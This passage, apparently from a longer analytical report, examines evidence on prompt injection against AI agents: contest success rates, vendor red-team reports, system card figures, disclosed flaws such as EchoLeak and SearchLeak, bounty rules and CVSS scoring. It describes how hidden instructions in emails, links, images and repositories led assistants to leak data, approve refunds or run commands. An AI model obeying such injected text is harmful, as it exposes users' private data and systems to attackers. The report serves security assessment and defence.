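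The highest transfer rates are based on only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points even if the attacks are unrelated. Contestants could also adapt attacks that worked on one model for use against another. An attack recorded against Opus 4.5 may therefore have started as an attack on a weaker model, and its success against that weaker model would then be expected.

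The largest family of similar attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks in it, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and presenting the attacker's text as the controls. As with the automated tools that Zorz describes, the number of successful attacks can greatly exceed the number of separate weaknesses.

### Capability and resistance

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models with higher scores, but the correlation of −0.31 was weak enough to arise by chance (p = 0.3). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although both models scored about 85% on the science test.

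With only 13 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the contest can't rule out a moderate link. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models did better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. The team concludes that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. The results are consistent with that, but the contest didn't test it by varying the training methods.

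### Why every model can fail at a low success rate

Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, about 60 would succeed, and the chance that none would is negligible. Almost any model will fail at least once in a contest this large, so knowing that every model failed at least once doesn't help distinguish good models from bad ones.

The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is more informative. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, attacks succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If contestants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack. Successes were therefore concentrated in fewer scenarios, either because those scenarios were easier or because contestants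 put more effort into them.

The average success rate is also a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. About 96.5% of all attempts in the 2025 contest failed, but the top five contestants tied at 924 successful combinations of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations, so each of the five broke at least 95% of them. For a company whose threat model includes a skilled, patient attacker, the top five's results are more relevant than the average.

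### How contestants and prizes shape the figures

A small share of participants produces most of the data. In 2026, the top 50 of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates, so uneven attention is less likely to explain the ranking.

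Success rates also depend on how contestants submit attacks. In 2026, contestants could read an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The success rate is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. The published rates use attempts, so a successful attack that a contestant didn't submit counts as a failure.

Contestants also learn during a competition. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. This shows that attacks kept working, but not that contestants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a template with one word changed counted as another success. For several models, successes rose faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found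 an effective method and reused it.

The 2025 prizes encouraged this reuse, since a method that worked on one model could earn points on 21 others. The prizes did not reward repeating a successful attack to test its reliability. Most attacks in the 2026 contest also ran only once per model, and many failed when the researchers retried them on the model they had originally broken.

Changing the prize rules would change which attacks contestants submit. Nasr and colleagues held a contest on AgentDojo tasks that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. This rewarded contestants for finding the essential part of an attack and gave them little reason to write the long, elaborate prompts that worked for some Arena contestants. One Arena contestant told Gray Swan that a Claude model had drafted a successful prompt of more than 4,000 words, so an attack credited to a human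 may be partly a model's work.

### The organisers' and sponsors' interests

Gray Swan sells Shade, an automated attack tool, and Cygnal, which monitors and blocks attacks. Its post on the 2026 results ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration, and alarming results help sell both products. The company raised $40 million in May 2026. In the investment announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) explains that Gray Swan trains the models behind Shade and Cygnal on attacks from the Arena. The rules of the 2025 contest had stated that the company didn't train its defences on participants' attacks. It may have changed its policy since then, but future contestants have reason to ask how it will use their work.

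Developers have a stake in these contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the 2025 contest, and developers are also among Gray Swan's customers. On its *Test Safety at Scale* page, Gray Swan offers them Arena results to cite in their safety reports and regulatory submissions. Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest, in which its own model did best, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Code names and automatic checks leave less room for favouritism, and the same model did best when the team reran the attacks. Still, only the two public institutes hold the full data, so other researchers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

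The institutes are less commercially involved, but the UK institute sponsored both contests and CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis in 2026.

### The October 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest prize pool yet, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, released scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). No results had appeared by early December.

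The results may not be comparable with those from March. For that contest, the organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the public Arena now offers only "guardrailed" models. If those guardrails include the vendors' filters, a lower success rate could reflect better filters as well as better models.

The contestants may change. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. A falling success rate could therefore also mean that a contest has lost some of its best attackers.

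### What an assessor can apply to a particular product

The contests give the company with the email assistant another reason to check outgoing mail as well as replies. The company can also use the rankings as one clue when choosing a model, provided they cover current versions. In the transfer tests, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated commonly used tests of resistance, so the contest's figures for GPT-5 may be well out of date.

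The success rates don't apply to real attacks. Contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger who emails the company would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks confined to a single turn. But the bound may not hold for a particular attacker, because the rates average over all contestants and a skilled attacker could do better. Real attackers can also follow up over several messages, which the contest didn't allow.

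Dziemian's post warns that even a 0.5% attack success rate matters because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but that rate applies only to hostile inputs. If the assistant reads 5,000 emails a day and one contains an attack with a 0.5% chance of success, an attack would succeed once every 200 days on average, not 25 times a day. If attempts are independent, a determined attacker who sends 200 such emails in a week would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

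The transfer results suggest that testers should start with attacks that have broken the most resistant models. Gray Swan hasn't published those attacks, but it offers to run the full set on request. Testers can also use its public software with their own attacks.

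## Reports from developers and testing firms

Companies that build or test LLM applications often have better access to real products than contestants or academic researchers. They may be able to read the source code, switch safeguards on and off, and test a product before release. But they decide which results to publish, and they sell either the products or the testing. Their reports are good evidence that an attack can work on real software, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is.

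### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team had completed by October 2024. Some operations tested models alone, and others tested complete applications such as AI assistants and plugins.

The team describes each weakness under five headings: the system, the actor, the attack methods, the weakness and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarizes a user's email. The actor is a scammer, and the attack method is to send an email with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. The team records the weakness separately from the attack methods because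 one weakness may allow several attacks and need several repairs. The red team finds the problems but leaves the repairs to the product teams.

The team plans a test by starting with the harm that could occur and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. It also considers what the model can do. Testing a small model with instructions in an unusual encoding would probably waste time because the model may not be able to read them, but a large model may understand and obey them. Microsoft's testers found that the larger models in its Phi-3 series generally followed users' instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

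Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks, which much academic research uses, rely on calculations from a model's internal parameters that show how changing the input would change the output. One model that accepted images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the request appeared as text in a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues support their claim with examples, but don't compare success rates for both kinds of attack on the same products. Still, most commercial products don't give customers the access that gradient-based attacks need, so real attackers have good reason to start with simple ones.

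One case shows why the team tests whole applications. Testers used prompts in less common languages to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this attack, because the functions and the data belonged to the application.

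The other case involved an application that processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal systems. Even a perfect prompt test would have missed this weakness because it was unrelated to how the model handled prompts. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The number of products shows how much experience the team has, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many products had a serious weakness. They also don't report how many attempts the testers needed. Microsoft chose the five case studies. Two are jailbreaks of models, two involve ordinary users with no attacker, and one is the FFmpeg flaw. None is an indirect prompt injection, although the team used that attack in a variety of operations.

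*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, in which the company works with outside universities, researchers and regional experts. The alliance could help adapt tests to other languages and cultures, which the 2025 report that Siva Kumar co-wrote had left as an open question. Whether it also makes the published evidence more independent depends on how freely the partners can choose their targets and report failures.

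### Google's continuous testing of Gemini

Google has published far more measurements, but only for one family of models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google's testers found their first successful injections by hand, but turned to automation because outputs varied and new versions arrived too quickly for manual testing.

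Each test starts with an invented conversation that contains private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation that contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that passes the private information to the attacker, not if it describes the call in its reply.

The attacker can't see the private conversation, so one attack text has to work in many different conversations. Automated attackers revise their texts on practice conversations, and Google then tests the texts on conversations the attackers haven't seen. The published attack success rate is the share of these new conversations in which the best text works. A rate of 70% therefore means that a single email could steal data from about 70% of such conversations, not that 70% of the attacker's drafts worked.

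In every setting, at least one of three automated attackers found a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of new conversations. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10. Microsoft's advice to try simple attacks first is still sensible, but testers can't assume that automated searches are too expensive for a real attacker.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped there. Instead, they let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5, with these results for attempts to steal passport numbers:

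| Automated attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request. Google reports that the training reduced attack success rates by about 47% on average, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six comparisons. Without Beam Search, the average drop would be about 29 points. A real attacker would also choose the method that works best. The training nearly halved TAP's success rate for email but barely changed it for the calendar.

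Google had used the email tool in training but not the calendar tool, so the training may protect less well when the model uses an unfamiliar tool. Some protection carried over, since both of the other attackers did much worse on the calendar than before the training.

A warning in the prompt helped more. After the untrusted text, Google told the model not to expose private information. In the calendar test, this reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Nasr and colleagues found that other defences based on prompt wording failed against adaptive attacks. Google's warning may have done better because it forbids the exact action the test measures. Shi and colleagues point out that the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

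Adapting an attack to a defence didn't always make it stronger. When Google tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against the three attackers, adapted attacks did worse than unadapted ones in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences give an automated search misleading feedback without stopping the best attacks. Testers of the email assistant should therefore also develop attacks on a copy with its defences switched off, then try them on the defended version.

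These rates apply to the model without the filters and other safeguards in Google's products. The tests also assumed that Gemini always retrieved the hostile text, and did not limit the attacker's queries or monitor for suspicious activity. The rates are useful for comparing versions of the model, but they don't estimate how often an attack on a Google product would succeed.

### Reading prompt injection results in a system card

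Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. To interpret a prompt injection result, a reader needs to know the surface (the kind of environment, such as a code editor or a browser), the number of attempts, which safeguards were on, and who ran the test.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, varied widely with these conditions. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

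Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two tests by Gray Swan, the company that runs the competitions described in the previous section. One is a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks from its competitions because they worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a screen. Gray Swan ran them without Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results for hostile instructions. Anthropic required its other classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests about subjects such as biology and hacking, to stay on.

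Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The tool-use rate is the closest match for the email assistant, but it measures resistance to attacks that contestants wrote for other models and applications.

The other test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models generated reasoning text before answering, a setting Anthropic calls "thinking".

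| Model | Attempts, probes off | Scenarios, probes off | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The two tests rank Anthropic's models differently, so a company choosing a model for a coding agent could reach opposite conclusions from the same document. On the benchmark, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, with attack success rates of 1.0% and 4.8% after 15 attempts. Against Shade, it did worse, with 9.26% of attempts succeeding compared with 2.68% for Opus 5. Shade's attacker had practised on the test scenarios, so its results are more relevant to an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the application. Anthropic calls this threat model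 deliberately permissive because real attackers usually know the target less well and repeated attempts may expose them.

The probes blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but at least one attack still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Difficulty varied widely, as in CAISI's experiment, since the other 22 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each.

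Very small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate run of Sonnet 5 without thinking, the success rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when Gray Swan turned the probes on. That is a rise from about 12 to 16 successes in 8,000 attempts, which is not good evidence that the probes made the model easier to attack.

### Why the same model can receive different scores

In July 2026, The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card lists 4.8% for the same model, and Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, which it could do because it had stopped reporting some older models that contestants had attacked directly. The increases may therefore reflect a harder set of attacks rather than weaker models. A customer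 who compared Opus 5's September rate with an older model's July rate could mistake the effect of the changed attack set for a difference between the models.

The system under test may also contain more than one model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request to Fable 5.1 as potentially dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. This happened in 23% of the benchmark runs and about half of the coding runs. Anthropic reports similar attack success rates for both models, with one success in 1,653 runs for Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1. But there were too few successes for a reliable comparison. The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 0.01% to 0.34% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.03% to 0.19% for Fable 5.1. The comparison is also uneven because Opus 4.8 answered mostly coding requests, for which attacks on this benchmark seldom succeeded.

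Testers can also record the wrong settings. Gray Swan found that models had used thinking in some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards. A change in the default settings had turned thinking on whenever testers left the option blank. Gray Swan corrected the error for the September card.

Comparisons between developers are harder still. Anthropic's card gives 15-attempt attack success rates for other companies' models on the Gray Swan benchmark. The lowest is 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most are between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Qwen 3.8 was not included in the screen tests, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. The conditions don't match closely enough to rank the developers, but the gaps are large enough that a customer would want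 the candidate models tested under identical conditions.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI measured in its own test environments and updated on 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two related models, Terra and Luna. Sol's 3.77% is lower than Fable 5.1's 9.26% against Shade, but the attackers and tasks were different, so the figures don't show which model is safer.

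OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to prompt injection than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the section on alignment, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to a prompt injection test that finds no failures. Citations of a system card should include the version's date as well as the model's name. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the tests above.

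### Outside assessors

Developers also invite other organisations to test their models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations before release, keeping the work open-ended so that outside teams can apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered subjects including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Offensive cybersecurity tests examine whether a model can help attack other systems, but they don't show whether a stranger's email can take control of an assistant that uses the model.

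The same distinction applies to METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could escape human control. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates assessments it carried out with a developer, such as its September 2026 work on Claude Opus 5.5, from those without company involvement, such as its work on DeepSeek's models. METR accepts no payment for the assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR access to their models and free use of them, so some of the work depends on their cooperation.

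In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access inside their laboratories but limited what they may publish. These assessors could check details that a system card may omit, such as failed runs or abandoned tests. For prompt injection, the value of this access depends on whether the agreed scope includes it. If a published assessment doesn't mention prompt injection, readers can't tell whether the assessors found nothing, didn't look, or had to leave it out.

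### What testing firms report

Security firms work for many clients, so they see a wider range of applications than any one developer. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws on more than 100 assessments in 2025 that involved generative AI. Kroll reports that its testers "frequently discovered a prompt injection vulnerability", but gives no percentage and doesn't define what it counted. Kroll sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when readers think the problem is common.

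Without a definition of "vulnerable", the same test results can yield very different percentages. Suppose a firm tests 100 applications, gets 90 to print a joke phrase, and finds 15 in which an attacker could steal data or spend money. The firm could truthfully report that 90% or 15% were vulnerable. Even with a clear definition, the percentage would describe the firm's clients, who are not a random sample of companies. They may be unusually careful, or have asked for a test because they already suspected a problem.

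Kroll's individual cases are more informative. One retailer used AI to read customers' invoices and issue refunds, with a manual review when something looked wrong. The testers got the application to approve a refund immediately by adding text to an invoice image. They also got past a filter at an online pharmacy and made a chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. They could make a health insurance application produce a guidance document containing malicious code, which an attacker might have used to steal health data.

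In one of Kroll's cases, a voice assistant checked callers' identities by asking about their past transactions, and could then reset their passwords. Kroll warns that a successful injection could have revealed the transactions and let an attacker take over the account, but it doesn't report that its testers did this. The case is therefore a plausible risk, unlike the refund, which is a confirmed weakness. Kroll doesn't name its clients or state how many attempts the attacks took, so outsiders can't check the results or estimate success rates.

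In both the refund case and Microsoft's test of an image-reading model, the teams succeeded by putting instructions in a picture. A test limited to typed text would have missed these attacks. If the email assistant can read images, its testers should include scanned invoices and screenshots among the hostile attachments.

### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed the research literature and public examples of red teaming in the AI industry. They found significant questions about what the term means and what such tests can contribute to regulation. They argue that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

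Developers have since answered part of this criticism. Anthropic's September 2026 card states the number of attempts, the safeguards and the tester, so readers can see some of the reasons two rates differ. The criticism still applies when a company publishes only the number of products it has tested, or calls a weakness frequent without giving a count.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work that they don't publish, and published reports can't confirm or rule this out. Independent researchers could learn more by interviewing testers at several companies about how they choose targets, how often they repeat an attack and which findings they leave out of their reports. The researchers would need to promise anonymity, because many testers work under confidentiality agreements. Testers may also describe the procedure they are supposed to follow rather than what they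 do under a deadline, so the researchers should compare the interviews with test records where clients allow it.

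## Disclosed vulnerabilities and how they are rated and repaired

Testing firms rarely name their clients, but a publicly disclosed vulnerability concerns a named product. Readers can often compare the finder's report with the vendor's advisory. Many such flaws also have a CVE number, a shared identifier listed in a public catalogue. Finders usually tell the vendor privately and publish only after a repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

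### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed Microsoft that a stranger could steal some of this information by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' account of the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-32711.

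*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal documents. Following instructions in the email, Copilot wrote an answer that contained confidential data and caused the employee's software to send that data to an outside server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click anything.

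Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a tester who checked only its tools might have concluded that it could not leak data. Similarly, even if the mail tool in the building-supplies company's email assistant rejects every outside address, the page that displays the assistant's answers may still contact other servers. Testers should therefore watch all network traffic.

The attack got past a filter for hostile instructions, a filter for outside links in answers, and a browser rule limiting which servers the page could contact. Only the first had to interpret language. The other two were ordinary web security, which conventional testers could have examined without a model.

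Aim's chief technology officer told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. The team then gave Microsoft a working demonstration. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first repair in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the full repair took five months. Microsoft made the final changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until June to publish. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

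The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe changed the software around the model. Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These measures can work even if the model still follows a hostile instruction. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the context, though they accept that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

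EchoLeak has been called the first known case of attackers' text causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The clearer advance was that EchoLeak needed no click from the user. The data theft was a demonstration by researchers, and there is no known victim.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to extract data from Copilot, through the enterprise version's search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text in the link as instructions and then searched whatever that employee could open, including emails, meeting notes and company files.

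The data leaked through two familiar kinds of web flaw. The page displayed part of Copilot's answer before a safety measure had taken effect, and a trusted Microsoft service could be made to contact an outside server. Varonis explains that the attack needed both flaws as well as the injected instructions. Repairing either flaw would have stopped this attack, even if Copilot had remained just as vulnerable to injected instructions.

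Varonis published a recorded demonstration but no success rate. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824, lists confidence in the report as "confirmed". This is good evidence that the attack worked, but it doesn't show how often. Outsiders can't measure the rate now because Microsoft repaired the flaw on its servers. With software that customers install, a researcher could keep the vulnerable version and rerun the attack.

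Microsoft published the advisory on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis's report. In it, Microsoft states that the repair is complete and customers don't need to do anything, but doesn't identify which component changed. Varonis recommends making AI output safe at the moment a page displays it, and checking whether trusted services can contact outside addresses. Both measures change the surrounding software but leave the model and the employee's access to files as they were.

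Varonis had earlier used the same method of injecting instructions against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt. Its researchers were surprised that the method also worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have more safeguards. After a repair, testers should therefore check related products as well as the one in the report.

### Flaws in coding agents

Coding agents often run commands with the developer's own permissions, so an attacker who controls one may be able to control the developer's computer. Attackers could exploit several flaws disclosed in 2026 without manipulating a model.

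In September, researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a zero-click flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that plugin marketplaces approve a particular version of a plugin and record its identifier. The agents requested the approved version but never checked that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could get unapproved code to run.

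Developers can close this gap with a comparison in ordinary code and confirm the fix with a pass/fail test. Training the model to resist injection would not help, since the faulty step doesn't depend on how the model interprets text. For the same reason, even a very large suite of hostile prompts would probably miss the flaw.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports a related problem with the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Eight flaws let a project received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unrepaired when the article appeared.

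eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration against Claude Code, in which Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed how a seemingly clean project could expose an agent to prompt injection, and the developer to remote control of the computer and theft of login details. Scanning a project for malicious code is therefore not enough, because harmless-looking text can steer an agent that has permission to run commands.

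Claude Code can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic announced a project to fix bypasses of this permission prompt together instead of one at a time, and warned that it would probably treat new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. The project concerns the agent's permissions, not the model's ability to recognise an attack.

Under the policy, a user's settings can also determine whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without approval, and other software then runs an altered file, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. A company that hires testers should still want to know about the weakness, because the company can turn the setting off.

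### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Many vendors run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of the 14 policies that addressed it, and jailbreaks in three of the 11 that addressed them. The often-quoted figures of 71% and 27% are shares of these small groups of policies.

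The largest vendors mostly judge reported attacks by the harm they cause. Microsoft rates an injection as serious if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. Anthropic's main programme covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes problems with what its models write.

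Vendors usually handle jailbreaks separately from other vulnerabilities. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for leaving them out of Google's bounty program. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google also pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.

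A vendor that leaves jailbreaks out of one programme may still address them elsewhere. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests) if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. Microsoft investigates some kinds of harmful content but gives them no severity rating.

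Reporting a leaked system prompt often earns no reward. Microsoft's rules state that such a leak is not a vulnerability, so the chatbot leak in NVISO's story would not qualify. OpenAI accepts leaks of its own proprietary information, including details of its models' reasoning, but doesn't list system prompts separately. Anthropic excludes model responses, which would probably rule out system prompt leaks too. A leaked prompt can still lead to a serious finding if a developer has put a password in it, but the repair is to move the password out of the prompt.

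Vendors' rules differ more for attacks that work only some of the time. OpenAI requires agent hijacking to succeed at least 50% of the time. Anthropic sets no minimum rate, but pays nothing if the report is not detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the problem. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI findings.

A minimum success rate keeps the vendor's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email attack that succeeds 10% of the time falls far below OpenAI's threshold, yet a stranger could probably make it work by sending it repeatedly. A short test can also misjudge whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. A company testing its own assistant shouldn't dismiss a leak just because it would not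 earn a bounty.

Programmes also restrict what researchers may do. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, not to keep any data they obtain, and to wait for written confirmation before disclosing the flaw. In return, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith.

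### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak uses version 3.1 and gives these answers:

| Question | Microsoft's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker act from? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
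| Must another person do something? | Yes | 0.62 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's security authority? | No | Selects the formula |
| How much confidential information is exposed? | High | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker alter data? | No | 0 |
| Can the attacker disrupt the service? | No | 0 |

The first four values determine how easy the flaw is to exploit:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84.

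Since only confidentiality is affected, the impact is

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.

The total is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or "medium" on its scale. Microsoft nevertheless rated SearchLeak "critical" under its separate severity system. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Changing the answer about user involvement from "yes" to "no" produces 7.5, so a disagreement over whether the click counts as user involvement could explain the difference, though other combinations of answers give the same score.

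EchoLeak scored 9.3. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's record, lists the answers behind this score. Starting from SearchLeak's answers and changing one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Answers | CVSS score |
|---|---|
| SearchLeak, as Microsoft scored it | 6.5 |
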